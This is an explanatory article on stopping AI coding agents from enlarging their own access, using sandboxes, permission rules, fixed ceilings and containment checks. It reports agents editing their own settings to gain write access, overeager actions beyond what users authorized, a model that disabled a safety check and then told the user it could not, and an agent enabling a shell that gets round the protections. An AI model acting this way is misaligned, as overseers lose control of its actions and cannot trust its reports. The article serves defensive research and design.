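# Preventing AI agents from widening their own filesystem, network and system access

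## Agents, tools and the access they are given

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell (a text interface for running commands), a file editor or a web client. The user states a task in ordinary language, and the model works through it by calling one tool after another. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing as this loop. Coding agents are a common example. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) notes that Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, Gemini CLI from Google and the open-source OpenHands all run commands, change files and open network connections on developers' own machines.

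Such an agent starts with broad access. By default, Codex runs with the permissions of the person who launched it, so without further limits it can do whatever that person can do, according to Wiesen in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. Developers therefore limit the agent's scope, meaning the set of operations on files, network destinations and privileged functions that it may perform at a given time. But the agent works with the same files and commands that a person would use to change those limits, so it may be able to loosen them itself. Self-widening, which is usually forbidden, occurs when an agent enlarges its own scope without a decision from outside.

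### A task that outgrows its limits

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in a web shop's code. The agent may write only in one project folder, `shop`, and may contact only one package registry, a public server from which programmers download libraries. While working, the agent finds that the fault is in a library in a second folder, `shared`, and that the repaired library will also need a table of tax rates from a web address the agent may not contact. The fix therefore requires write access to `shared` and network access to that address, neither of which the developer foresaw.

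Developers can foresee some of this. A sample configuration in OpenAI's *Permissions* opens two folders to the agent, one for an application and one for a shared library. It keeps a subfolder read-only, blocks the files where programmers usually store passwords, and lists the web domains the agent may contact. In the web shop case, the developer did not open `shared` in advance, so the agent needs a grant, which is an addition to its scope from someone entitled to make it, ideally for a named purpose and a limited time.

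Christodorescu and colleagues argue that an agent's permissions are harder to set in advance than a phone app's. An Android app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can declare the permissions it needs before anyone installs it, and an analyst can check the code against the declaration. An agent has only the task description, which can change from one minute to the next. In their example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs to open that issue and write in the comment box, but it needs no other access to the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right set of permissions changes. Clearing the agent's memory and working out a new set would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned. Christodorescu and colleagues describe how to adjust permissions while the agent still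 holds untrusted text in memory as an open research problem.

### From the model's output to the operating system

The model produces text, and a program called the harness runs the tool calls in that text and applies permissions to them. The model never accesses the disk directly. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, where the harness runs on the developer's machine and the model usually runs in the cloud.

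The harness first assembles a prompt containing the available tools, a description of the agent's limits, the current folder and the user's request. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is structured text giving a tool's name and arguments. In Bolin's worked example, the user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model returns a call to the shell tool, specifying a command that prints the file and the folder in which to run that command. The command has no effect on the machine until the harness runs it. The harness then appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again. A single turn can include hundreds of these calls.

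When the web shop agent tries to write a corrected line to a file in `shared`, Claude Code first runs any hooks, according to Anthropic's documentation. Hooks are small programs that a user or an organisation installs to inspect tool calls. A hook can deny the call, but if it approves, the permission rules still apply. The harness checks rules that deny the call first, then rules that require asking the user, then rules that allow the call, and it applies the first match. A broad denial therefore overrides a narrower permission. If neither the rules nor the current mode decides the call, the harness used to pause and ask the user by default. In 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the company made a classifier the standard reviewer on most of its plans, so an automatic check replaces most prompts.

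A shell call that passes these checks becomes a running process, and the operating system can still stop it. Wiesen explains that the system launches each Codex command with reduced permissions, and that every process the command starts inherits them. When one of these processes tries to write to the file in `shared`, the kernel (the core of the operating system, through which programs reach the disk and the network) checks those permissions and blocks the write.

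Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes a setup in which commands inside the sandbox can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy allows connections to approved domains. A connection to a new domain prompts the user for approval, unless an administrator has set the proxy to block all new domains automatically.

When an action is refused, the model receives the error as the result of its tool call. The agent can then report the obstacle, request access, or try another route. For access requests, OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes an approval procedure that the Codex harness falls back to when a task must go beyond the sandbox.

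### Instructions, rules and operating-system limits

Three quite different things can keep the web shop agent from writing in `shared`, and people easily confuse them because all three may be worded in nearly the same way.

An instruction is text that the model reads. A developer might write "only change files in `shop`" in the prompt or in a project's notes for the agent. Bolin shows that Codex also inserts a description of its sandbox into the prompt, along with guidance on when to ask for permission. An agent that knows its limits can avoid pointless attempts, but the text is still only advice. Anthropic states that instructions shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what the harness allows.

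Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that better training could turn an instruction into a reliable limit. Security engineers try to base a system's guarantees on a small set of components that behave predictably, but a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. A model that correctly refuses unauthorized access 99% of the time still fails 1% of the time, and attackers can search systematically for inputs that cause those failures. No one can yet prove that a model will always follow a policy, and the paper calls a provable defense based on such a model "challenging—perhaps impossible". Training still reduces the number of bad attempts, so the argument is against relying on it alone.

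A permission rule is a condition that the harness checks before it runs a tool call. The check is ordinary code, so persuasive text in the prompt cannot change its result. But it examines the text of the call, and a differently worded command can run the same program. A permitted script can also open files that the command does not name. Anthropic therefore warns that a rule against a shell command is not a security boundary around the program. UT Austin's teaching slides, *Permissions and sandboxing*, treat such rules as guardrails against accidents.

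A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits what a program can read, write and reach. These limits apply to each operation, whatever command led to it. In the coding agents discussed here, the sandbox does not cover every tool. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, while the built-in file editor is limited only by permission rules. In Codex, Bolin notes, tools from outside servers must enforce their own guardrails. These tools usually connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for attaching tools to agents.

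The table shows how Claude Code would behave in the web shop, according to its documentation, with the sandbox on and rules that deny access to `shared` and the new address.

| Attempted operation | Permission rules in the harness | Operating-system sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| The built-in editor changes a file in `shared` | Block it | Does not cover it |
| A familiar shell command names the file | Block it | Blocks it |
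| A script opens the file on its own | Miss it | Blocks it |
| An MCP tool changes the file | Can block the tool as a whole | Does not cover it |
| A build script contacts the tax-rate address | Web-tool rules alone miss it | The proxy blocks it |

Neither column is enough without the other, which is why Anthropic recommends using both.

Even a limit set outside the model can be bypassed. Wiesen's first Windows prototype restricted network access by changing the settings that common programs use to go online, so that their traffic led nowhere. This stopped many ordinary tools from connecting, but a program with its own networking code could ignore the settings, so Wiesen calls the restriction "advisory". The redesign runs offline commands under a separate Windows account and has the system firewall block all outbound traffic from that account. The redesign requires someone with administrator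 rights to approve its setup.

Codex and Claude Code have different sandbox defaults. Codex applies its sandbox in the default permissions mode, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that network access is off by default. In Claude Code, the sandbox is off until the user enables it, according to UT Austin. If the sandbox is enabled but cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands anyway, though an administrator can make this a hard failure. The UT Austin instructor's own settings are looser. They approve every shell command except those blocked by about twenty denial rules aimed at classic disasters. He commits his work, pushes it to a server and reviews the changes, and he tells students not to start with these settings.

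### Why the decision sits apart from the enforcement

A kernel enforces whatever policy it is given, even a careless one. The University of Vermont advises its staff and students that sandbox limits hold regardless of what a command does, but that users can widen some of them because a permission to read overrides a denial. It therefore helps to consider who sets a limit separately from what enforces it.

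In security engineering, a policy decision is the choice to allow a request for access, deny it or pass it to a person. An enforcement point is the component that carries out the decision. NIST, the US standards institute, based its 2020 *Zero Trust Architecture* on this distinction, which it took partly from an older access-control standard. The guidance concerns company networks and predates coding agents, but its "subjects" include software that requests access as well as people. In NIST's design, a policy engine makes and logs each decision, and a policy administrator passes the result to the enforcement points. These components communicate over a control plane, a channel separate from the one that carries ordinary data.

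The two jobs are separate partly because they need different abilities. The kernel can check each of the thousands of writes in a build, but it has no information about why the agent needs `shared`. The developer cannot inspect thousands of writes, but can weigh the repair against the risk to other projects that use the same library. The separation also stops the agent from granting its own requests. If the web shop agent could edit the sandbox's list of allowed folders, it could add folders to it, and the kernel would enforce the edited list.

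NIST compares the placement of enforcement points to airport security. Passengers pass through one checkpoint into a boarding area where everyone is trusted. The checkpoint can't control what happens beyond it, so NIST wants the trusted area to be as small as possible and the checks to be as close as possible to the resource. Approving a shell command in the harness is a similar checkpoint. Once a script is running, only limits on file access and network connections can still restrain it.

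Codex exposes these parts to the user as separate settings. The sandbox mode determines what commands can touch, the approval policy determines when the agent must ask, and another setting determines whether the reviewer is the user or a second agent. OpenAI notes that changing the reviewer does not change the sandbox boundary. The parts don't have to run as separate programs, and NIST accepts that one component may do several jobs. Claude Code's harness, for example, both evaluates a permission rule and blocks the call. The model can do neither, which is what matters for preventing an agent from widening its own access.

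### Four reasons to seek more access

An agent may try to access `shared` or the tax-rate address for very different reasons. Anthropic lists four in its description of the classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions.

The agent may make an honest mistake about what its action will affect. The web shop agent might think `shared` is a private copy when three other projects depend on it.

An agent may be overeager, and take an action the user didn't authorize in order to finish a harmless task, with no attacker involved. *Overeager Coding Agents* classes this as a failure of authorization rather than capability, because the agent can do the job but does damage through sensible-looking steps that nobody approved. Users rarely list what is off-limits, so *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) measures overeagerness against the user's "effective mandate",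 meaning what a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorized. If the developer said to stay in `shop`, editing `shared` exceeds that mandate, even if the test requires it.

The agent may be misled by prompt injection, which is text in material it reads that it mistakes for instructions from its user. A note planted in a downloaded package might tell the web shop agent to send the project's files to a new address. A filter cannot discard every instruction the agent finds, because some, such as those in tool documentation, should change what it does. Christodorescu and colleagues say the difference between useful guidance and an attack depends on where the text came from and how far it moves the agent from its task.

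The agent may also have a goal of its own that neither the user nor an attacker gave it. When Anthropic published the list, it wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tests each model for it before release. This is Anthropic's own account of its models at that time.

Anthropic tuned its classifier to overeager actions and honest mistakes because internal testing had supplied examples of both, but its defense for all four reasons is to block the action. The kernel also refuses the write to `shared` whatever the reason. The reason matters much more to whoever must then decide whether to grant access. A developer who would open the folder for a real repair would refuse a request that began with a planted note, but the two requests may look exactly alike.

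## The rule that an agent may not widen its own access

If S is an agent's scope, no sequence of actions that S permits may enlarge S, and only a decision made outside the agent may do so. This rule is meant to prevent the agent from opening a folder such as `shared` without anyone outside it deciding to allow that. The developer still makes that decision, though a misleading request may lead them to make a bad one.

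The rule mentions sequences because one permitted action can enable a later one to widen the agent's access, and checking each action once at the start of the task would miss this. For example, S may stop the agent from writing to the settings that define S but let it move the folder that holds them to a place where it can write. The move changes no permissions, but the agent can then rewrite them all. A designer who wants to check one action at a time must therefore show that no permitted action enlarges the scope in any state the agent could bring about. Each scope then contains the next (S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂ and so on), so no number of steps can take the agent beyond S₀.

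What an agent can do at a given moment depends on the policy (the stored list of permissions), the program that enforces it, and the approvals that program has accepted. The agent's access can widen only if at least one of these changes. If the agent is allowed to rewrite the policy, alter the enforcing program or produce an approval, it can widen its own access. The policy, the enforcing program and the channel for approvals must therefore all be outside what the agent can change.

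The rule has to cover indirect changes to the policy too. A program with more authority than the agent might read a file that the agent can write, and update the policy to match. That file is then in effect part of the policy, and the program is a confused deputy, meaning one that is led to use its authority on behalf of a caller with less authority. The agent must be able to send requests through the approval channel, but it must not be able to write the answer or alter a request after someone has approved it.

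### The settings file inside and outside the folder

Suppose the web shop's harness reads its limits from a settings file in `shop`, with the rest of the project. At the start, S contains permission to write anywhere in `shop` and to contact the package registry. The agent traces the fault to `shared` and adds that folder to the list in the settings file. S permits the edit because the file is in `shop`. Once the harness reloads its settings, S also contains permission to write in `shared`, and the kernel allows the repair. The agent broke the rule when it edited the settings, before it touched `shared`, and a log of refused operations would be empty.

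*When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) reports a real case of an agent widening its own access in Dispach, a program that runs agents and gives each one a tool for editing its own configuration. A user wanted a new file in the home directory, but the agent's permissions did not cover that directory. The agent added the directory to its own list of writable places and saved the file there.

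If the developer moves the settings file to a folder the agent cannot write to, the same edit fails and S keeps its two permissions. But this protects only the policy. If the harness's program files are in `shop`, the agent can alter the code that reads the list, and if the harness records approvals there, the agent can add an approval itself. The developer also has to move these files or make them protected paths, which stay read-only to the agent even inside a writable folder.

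Teams often want to keep some settings in the project so that everyone shares them. A harness can allow this if the project's file can only remove permissions from a list kept outside the project. An agent that edits the file can then, at worst, undo the project's extra restrictions, so the list has to be acceptable without them.

### Two neighbouring principles

Least privilege concerns the size of S. *The Agent Access Model*, a design by Silverlock published by the internet company Cloudflare, describes it as giving an agent enough authority to complete its task and no more. The rule against self-widening concerns who can change S. An agent that can write to every folder on a machine except those holding its policy, its harness and its approvals may satisfy this rule, even though it has far more access than it needs for the web shop. An agent confined to `shop` has a small scope, but it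 breaks the rule if the settings file is in that folder.

Perfect least privilege would usually exclude the settings file as well, since repairing a test doesn't require it. In practice, people grant access by folder, so the agent gets access to the settings file along with the rest of the folder. When the task is to change the settings, such as when a developer asks the agent to tidy up its own configuration, least privilege would allow the agent to write to that file, but the rule would still forbid it.

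The requirement to stay within scope applies to single actions. An agent that tries to write in `shared` and fails has acted outside its scope but has not widened it. An agent can also widen its scope using only actions that S permits, for example by editing a settings file in `shop`. Monitoring for forbidden operations will catch the failed write but miss the edit, so the limits themselves need protection.

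### Capability, scope and gate settings

Banning all changes to an agent's configuration would be simple, but it would stop the agent from doing things users reasonably ask for, such as setting up a weekly report. Hossain and Mahmud divide the settings into three classes and let the agent change only the first.

| Class | What the setting determines | Examples in Dispach |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the agent may do | Enabled tools, schedules, model settings |
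| Scope | Where it may act and who may reach it | Writable directories, the list of people who may message it, the network address on which it listens |
| Gate | How the enforcement mechanism works | The list of forbidden commands, the check on writes after the agent reads untrusted material |

"Scope" is narrower here than S, which covers every permitted operation. Enabling a calendar tool adds operations to S, so the exact rule would require an outside decision, but Hossain and Mahmud require none. Their division is sound as long as the existing scope and gate settings restrict each new tool. A second file editor, for instance, adds nothing dangerous if it can write only in the directories already on the list. The division fails for a tool that those settings don't restrict, such as a shell in Dispach. The agent may enable a shell, because that is a capability change, and can then use it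 to rewrite the whole configuration file. Hossain and Mahmud limit their guarantee to changes made through the configuration tool, and state that anyone relying on it must not give the agent a shell.

A containment floor is a check that refuses an agent's changes to its own scope and gates. The tested version protected six settings. For five of them, it refused every new value, even a stricter one, because the tool cannot always tell a narrower value from a wider one. For the sixth, the write check, it refused only the value that turns the check off. If developers add a setting later, the agent cannot change it until someone lists it as changeable. In tests without this protection, models often widened their own limits while handling ordinary requests.

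Sorting settings by hand is error-prone. The original floor of six settings omitted several that affect what an agent can reach. By October 2026 the floor had grown to nine categories, and the additions included limits on reading, the owner's connected accounts and the choice of which skills (reusable packages of instructions) may run code.

### Sources of the rule in the 1960s and 1970s

Hossain and Mahmud trace these principles to Dennis and Van Horn in 1966, Anderson in 1972, and Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975. All of them were writing about computers that several people shared.

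Dennis and Van Horn, at MIT, proposed that each computation run inside a "sphere of protection", defined by a list of capabilities. Each capability pointed to an object, such as a stretch of memory, and listed the operations allowed on it. A computation could create an inferior sphere and pass capabilities down to it, with fewer rights if it chose, but it could not pass down a right it lacked. If a process in the inferior sphere attempted something outside its list, the system suspended it and started a process in the superior sphere to handle the attempt. A coding agent's harness does much the same when the sandbox blocks a command and the harness refers it to a reviewer.

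*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, set conditions for the enforcing program, which it called a reference monitor. The monitor must check every attempt by a program to use a protected object. Programs must be unable to tamper with it or bypass it, and it must be small enough for people to verify that it works. The ban on tampering is the part of the practical condition that concerns the enforcing program.

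The same problem applies to the policy itself. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, illustrates it with a user called O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara could ever read a file, one must check whether he has access now, whether he may change the record of who has access, whether he may change the record of who may change that record, and so on. The web shop agent must be blocked at every such level, so it must not be able to write in `shared`, edit the list of writable folders, or change the permissions on the file holding that list.

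Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend basing access decisions on permission rather than exclusion, so that the default is no access. They credit E. Glaser with suggesting this principle in 1965. Allowlists follow it, as does the treatment of new settings in Dispach.

*Exo* (2026) is a design for agents that rewrite parts of their own harness while running. It limits their edits at the boundary an operating system would use. The agent may edit its tools, its memory and the way it assembles prompts, but not the layer beneath, which holds the sandboxes, the privileged resources and the lasting record of its history. A separate guardian controls when edited code takes effect.

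### Permissions that can only shrink

Some widely used systems enforce part of this rule by letting a program give up access but not regain it.

The Linux process setting no_new_privs stops a process from gaining rights by starting another program. Without it, some programs run with the rights of their owner, often the administrator, no matter who starts them. The process's descendants inherit the setting, and none of them can clear it. The setting does not remove rights the process already holds, so a harness has to drop those first.

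Landlock, also part of Linux, lets an ordinary process restrict its own access to files and, in newer versions, to some network operations. Each new set of restrictions adds a layer, and every layer must allow an operation that Landlock covers. If two layers permit the sets L₁ and L₂, the process is left with S ∩ L₁ ∩ L₂, which cannot be larger than S. Files that were open before the restriction remain usable, so the harness should apply the layers before the agent's command starts and pass it no open files that it shouldn't have.

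On OpenBSD, a program can use a function called pledge to promise that it will make only certain kinds of system call, such as those that read files. It can later drop operations from the promised set but cannot add any. However, if it keeps the right to start other programs, those programs start without its restrictions unless it set promises for them in advance, so a harness that relies on pledge has to set them.

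Access tokens can work the same way. A macaroon, a kind of token that Google researchers introduced in 2014, starts as an identifier and a signature computed from it with the server's secret key. Anyone holding the token can add a restriction, such as "read only" or "expires at noon", by computing a new signature from the restriction, with the old signature as the key:

sig₁ = HMAC(sig₀, restriction)

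HMAC is easy to compute and, in practice, impossible to reverse. The holder passes on the restriction and sig₁ but withholds sig₀. The recipient can't recover sig₀, so it can't remove the restriction. The server knows the secret key and checks the token by recomputing the chain. The method protects against the recipient, such as a sub-agent, but not against the agent that added the restriction, which still has the broader token.

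The problem is harder in Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, because some users need to write permissions for others. Unless they have a special permission, users who create roles can include only permissions they already hold, and a similar check applies when they assign a role to someone. These checks don't cover every indirect way to gain access. An account that may start programs in one section of the cluster can usually run them under other service accounts there, which gives it those accounts' access. Administrators therefore keep work that needs different levels of trust in separate sections.

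### Why no general check for leaks exists

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed in 1976 that no program can determine, for every set of permission rules, whether someone could eventually gain a right they shouldn't have.

They described a protection system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each object. Each cell lists the rights that the row's user or program has over the column's object. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, changes the table by adding or deleting rights or by creating or destroying rows and columns. They asked whether, from a given starting table, some sequence of commands could put a particular right into a cell that lacked it, which they called a leak.

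The proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of computation. Rights in the cells stand for the symbols on the machine's tape, and the commands imitate its steps. The commands leak the right exactly when the machine reaches a chosen final state. A program that could always predict leaks could therefore predict whether any computation reaches that state, and Turing's work had shown that no program can. A program can predict leaks in some restricted systems, including those in which each command makes only one elementary change, but real systems rarely fit the restrictions.

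A fixed ceiling avoids the difficulty because it requires no prediction. The enforcing program keeps a set of permitted effects that no command can enlarge, and it can easily check whether each operation belongs to that set. Which rights the agent will end up with inside the set remains undecidable in general, but the answer doesn't affect the outer limit. The ceiling is less precise as a result, since it may permit a great deal that the agent could never have reached.

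### A proof for fixed ceilings

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, prove such a limit for agents whose memory, tools and instructions change while they work. When the user authorizes a task, the grant fixes a ceiling B, a set of effects such as changing a file in a named folder. The active authority P is the part of B in force at the moment. The system running the agent may propose a new active authority at any time, and a monitor outside the agent cuts the proposal down to its overlap with B:

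P = P(proposed) ∩ B

For an action a, let Req(a) be the effects that the monitor has verified as requested, and Eff(a) the effects that the action really has. The monitor admits the action only if Req(a) lies within P. It follows that

Eff(a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B

The first step in this chain assumes that the request covers everything the action will do. The second is the monitor's check, and the third follows from the overlap with B. To extend the result from admitted actions to everything the agent does, Zhang and Zhang assume complete mediation, which means that protected effects occur only through actions the monitor has admitted. They also assume that the agent cannot alter the monitor and that any authority it delegates stays under a ceiling issued by the user. If all this holds, no change to the agent can make its effects exceed what the user authorized.

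The reasoning is short, and nearly all the difficulty is in meeting its assumptions. Complete mediation fails in the web shop if the monitor checks shell commands while an outside tool writes files unchecked. The assumption about requests is even harder to meet, because "run the tests" sounds local but a test script can open a network connection. In a case that Zhang and Zhang construct, the harness loads a new network tool without notifying the monitor. The agent then runs its tests with the output routed to the new server, and the monitor allows it because the request appears to be for local tests. The agent can repeat this indefinitely. Kernel limits and a network proxy help because they act on the connection itself.

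Zhang and Zhang face the same undecidability. An agent with a shell can run any program, so determining exactly what it could achieve would require solving the halting problem, which is deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. They therefore state their guarantee in terms of the ceiling, which is known when the task starts and needs no analysis.

The design lets an agent earn more access up to the ceiling, B. For example, a record of passing tests might lead the system to activate more of B. The agent may be able to fake that record, but at worst its active access, P, rises to B, which the user had already accepted. A tighter guarantee needs evidence that the agent can't produce during the session, such as a person's countersignature or an evaluation run by someone else. This counts against schemes that grant autonomy in stages as an agent proves itself. Such a scheme guarantees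 only that the agent will stay within the highest stage its own conduct can reach, whatever stage it is at today, so it guarantees no limit at all if good performance can remove the last one.

### Hard cases

**The owner asks for wider access in the chat.** The web shop's developer types "go ahead and edit `shared`", and the agent updates its own settings. The decision seems to come from outside the agent, as the rule requires, but it reaches the settings only through the model, which also reads web pages, package notes and messages from other people. Hossain and Mahmud's tool refuses the change even when the owner asks, because it cannot distinguish the owner's message from a stranger's. Their clearest example is the list of people who may message the agent. If the agent could extend that list, someone could send it a message persuading it to add them. The refusal sent to the agent reads,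 in part, "widening where you may write is not yours to do". The owner has to edit the file directly, which is a nuisance when they have just said what they want. An approval prompt would satisfy the rule with less inconvenience if the harness displayed it and processed the owner's answer without involving the model.

**The agent installs a plugin.** Whether this widens S depends on where the plugin runs and whether it comes with its own password for an outside service. A code formatter that runs inside the sandbox has the same limits as any other command, so the agent can install it freely. A plugin that runs outside the sandbox or brings its own password adds resources the agent could not reach before, so someone else must approve it, however useful it is. Similarly, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that when an agent saves a new skill or rule from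 experience, success on one task is evidence that the update works but doesn't authorize wider use. A plugin update can also change what the plugin does without changing its name or description, so approval should cover the limits it runs under as well as its name.

**The agent starts a sub-agent.** If a sub-agent began with the harness's default permissions, its parent could escape its own limits by delegating the forbidden part of the work. Zhang and Zhang require a sub-agent's authority to lie within both the parent's authority and the needs of the subtask. For example, a sub-agent that looks up library documentation for the web shop might be allowed to contact the registry but not to write anything. Each sub-agent can pass on no more authority than it received, so no chain of sub-agents can exceed the limit the user set. Two sub-agents might still combine their permissions, so Zhang and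 Zhang also require each action to be valid under a single grant. Silverlock treats the parent and all its sub-agents as one task with a shared limit. If one of them loses access after reading sensitive data, the others lose it too.

**Many small grants add up.** The developer lets the agent read `shared`, then write there, then contact the tax-rate address, then read a file of passwords that a test requires. Each request looks reasonable by itself, but together they let the agent read passwords and send data out. The agent hasn't broken the rule, because the developer approved each request. The proof helps little, because its limit is everything the user has granted, which grows with each approval. A ceiling on access for the whole task does help if the developer sets it before the first request. It could allow writing in `shared` but exclude the password file, regardless of later approvals.

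Grants that expire reduce how much the agent can do at any one time. Zhang and Zhang suggest dropping permissions that the agent has not used for a set number of steps, but they note that an agent able to earn a permission once can earn it again. They also don't claim to control the flow of information, so the ceiling may allow an agent both to read a secret and to send a message that reveals it. Silverlock addresses this combination with the example of an agent that compares payment records every night. Its ceiling at first lets it open support cases with the payment company, but the system removes that access for the rest of the task before the agent receives the first protected report. A planted instruction to attach account histories to a support case then fails.

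Changes to the agent that look harmless individually can also combine to widen its access. Adding a permitted library and then editing a permitted configuration file may together open a network path that neither opens alone. Zhang and Zhang call this compositional drift and regard it as the main open problem in their model. A monitor can recheck the agent's possible effects before each action, but it has to overestimate them, so it will sometimes stop safe work.

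### The cost of a fixed ceiling

A fixed ceiling can block useful work. The web shop's developer didn't foresee the tax-rate address, and Christodorescu and colleagues argue that agents' needs are hard to foresee in general. Zhang and Zhang accept that a low ceiling interrupts useful work and that a high one guarantees little. They have no general method for choosing a ceiling, and leave the choice to product defaults, company policy or the rules for a particular task. They also don't measure how often a ceiling would interrupt useful work.

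Separating the ceiling from the active scope answers part of the objection. The developer could set a ceiling that includes `shared`, start the agent with only `shop`, and open `shared` when the agent needs it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a system in which authority shrinks and recovers under a ceiling that the responsible person declares. During a severe market disruption, a trading agent might be reduced from placing orders to making recommendations, because the tests that justified its authority no longer apply. New evidence can restore that authority. Shajari tested the design only in controlled trading scenarios with a simulated broker, so the results show that the software can work this way, but not that the ceilings suit other work.

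Flexibility within an agent's access limit doesn't help when the agent needs an address outside that limit. Zhang and Zhang allow the user to issue a new grant. Silverlock is stricter and requires a newly authorized task in a fresh, isolated environment, so not even a person can widen the access of a task that is already running. He expects broad restrictions to block harmless activity, and proposes that people use the record of refusals to improve the permissions for future tasks. But he warns that repeated refusals are weak evidence by themselves, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

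Silverlock's approach causes little trouble after the first few runs of a nightly job that does the same thing each time. It is much more disruptive for open-ended programming, where a fresh start can throw away an hour of investigation. The objection applies only to the ceiling. A developer can do without a ceiling and approve each request as it comes while still following the rule against self-widening, as long as the policy, the enforcing program and the approvals stay out of the agent's reach. The developer then loses a limit that would hold if one of those approvals were a mistake.

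## How often agents widen their access, and what stops them

Acting outside a scope and changing that scope are separate failures, so we can infer little about one from a high rate of the other. For example, an agent that often deletes the wrong file may never change its own settings.

Researchers detect a change of scope by comparing the agent's settings before and after a task. To detect an action outside scope, they need a list of what the user authorized, so the result depends partly on who wrote the list. Only one of the five experiments described here measured changes of scope.

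### Eighteen requests to an agent that can edit its settings

Hossain and Mahmud ran that experiment on Dispach, whose agents can edit their own configuration. Every case began with a new agent and conversation. The agent could read and change its settings, and its instructions stated that six other tools existed but were switched off.

The eighteen requests came in three groups of six. Direct requests named the setting to change. Indirect requests asked only for a result, but the shortest way to get it was to change one of the six settings that the containment floor protects. In one of these, the user wanted to reach the agent from a laptop on the same wifi, and the obvious solution was to make the agent listen on an address other machines could reach. The remaining six were controls, which asked for harmless changes that should succeed, such as adding a schedule. A protection that works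 only by blocking everything would fail these controls. All eighteen requests gave the agent permission to change its settings.

Hossain and Mahmud sent these requests under six conditions. In one, nothing protected the settings. In three, the agent's instructions contained a prohibition that named the six settings, described the six forbidden effects, or did both. In the last two, the floor checked each change before saving it. One of these used tool descriptions that never mentioned the floor, and the other used Dispach's standard descriptions, which name the protected settings.

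For each case they recorded separately whether the agent attempted a protected change and whether the change was in the file when the turn ended. They judged attempts by the arguments the tool received and outcomes by the contents of the file. They ignored the agent's own account, which was sensible because in one case the model switched off a safety check and then told the user that it could not do so. Before calling any model, they also confirmed that all six changes could be saved when the floor was absent, so that a change that failed for technical reasons would not be mistaken for restraint.

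The main model was GPT-5.6 Luna, which the paper describes as a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available. In most conditions it received each request six times, so the twelve requests aimed at protected settings produced 72 cases in each of those conditions.

| Condition (GPT-5.6 Luna) | Indirect requests: attempted / saved | Direct requests: attempted / saved |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 8 / 8 of 36 | 17 / 17 of 36 |
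| Prohibition naming the settings | 10 / 10 of 36 | 0 / 0 of 36 |
| Prohibition describing the effects | 0 / 0 of 36 | 19 / 19 of 36 |
| Both prohibitions | 3 / 3 of 18 | 1 / 1 of 18 |
| Floor, not mentioned to the agent | 3 / 0 of 36 | 23 / 0 of 36 |
| Floor, with Dispach's usual descriptions | 0 / 0 of 35 | 25 / 0 of 36 |

With no protection, the model saved a protected value in 25 of 72 cases, or 35%. On the wifi request, it opened the agent to the local network in five of six passes. The incident that prompted the research, in which an agent gave itself write access to the home directory, did not recur in 24 passes of the request modelled on it. Hossain and Mahmud call the changes made after indirect requests compliance rather than initiative, because every one did what the user had literally asked for. The model changed its settings because that was the easiest way to help, not because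 it was seeking power over them.

### Each prohibition stopped one vocabulary

The prohibition that named the settings prevented every change on the direct requests, which used the same names. It had no measurable effect on the indirect requests, where the model made 10 changes in 36 cases, compared with 8 with no protection. One indirect request concerned a secrets manager, a program that stores passwords and keys. In all six passes, the model changed the setting that determines which access token callers must present, although the prohibition named that setting.

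The prohibition that described effects had the opposite result. It stopped every indirect request but barely changed the figure for direct ones, which was 19 of 36, against 17 without it. Hossain and Mahmud conclude that the model compares the prohibition with the wording of the request rather than working out what the change would do. Combining the two texts helped, but in the single run that tested this, the model still saved protected changes in 4 of 36 cases, against 12 with no protection.

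People testing a written rule have to vary the request as well as the wording of the rule, because whether the agent follows the rule depends on how the user phrases the request. If a developer writes "never change the list of writable folders" and then asks the agent to change the list of writable folders, it will refuse. The developer may conclude that the rule works, but the test shows only that the agent recognizes a request that repeats the rule's wording.

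The prohibition naming the settings had no visible benefit on a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters. The model saved protected values in 8 of 11 cases with the prohibition and 7 of 12 without it.

### A check at the point of writing

Across both models and both versions of the floor, the agents attempted a protected change in 65 of 167 cases, and the floor blocked every attempt. On the main model, harmless changes succeeded about as often with the two versions of the floor (22 of 35 and 20 of 32) as with no protection (21 of 36). These rates are low with and without the floor because the model often failed to find the right setting.

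Agents that refused a request usually still helped the user in some way. In one reply to the wifi request, the agent had turned on its network interface for programs on the same machine and explained that it was not allowed to open the interface to other machines. The user could then decide whether to edit the file.

Hossain and Mahmud also wrote seventeen requests to find gaps in the floor. Some described the change without naming any setting, some placed a protected setting inside a larger block of configuration, and some followed a refusal with an insistent second message. With no protection, the main model saved a protected value in 31 of 51 cases. With the floor, it tried to save one in 33 of 98 cases and never succeeded. However, in all five valid passes of a request to stop being denied, it enabled the shell. The floor permits this, but the shell offers a way around the floor. The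 result of 0 in 167 therefore applies only to deployments that withhold the shell.

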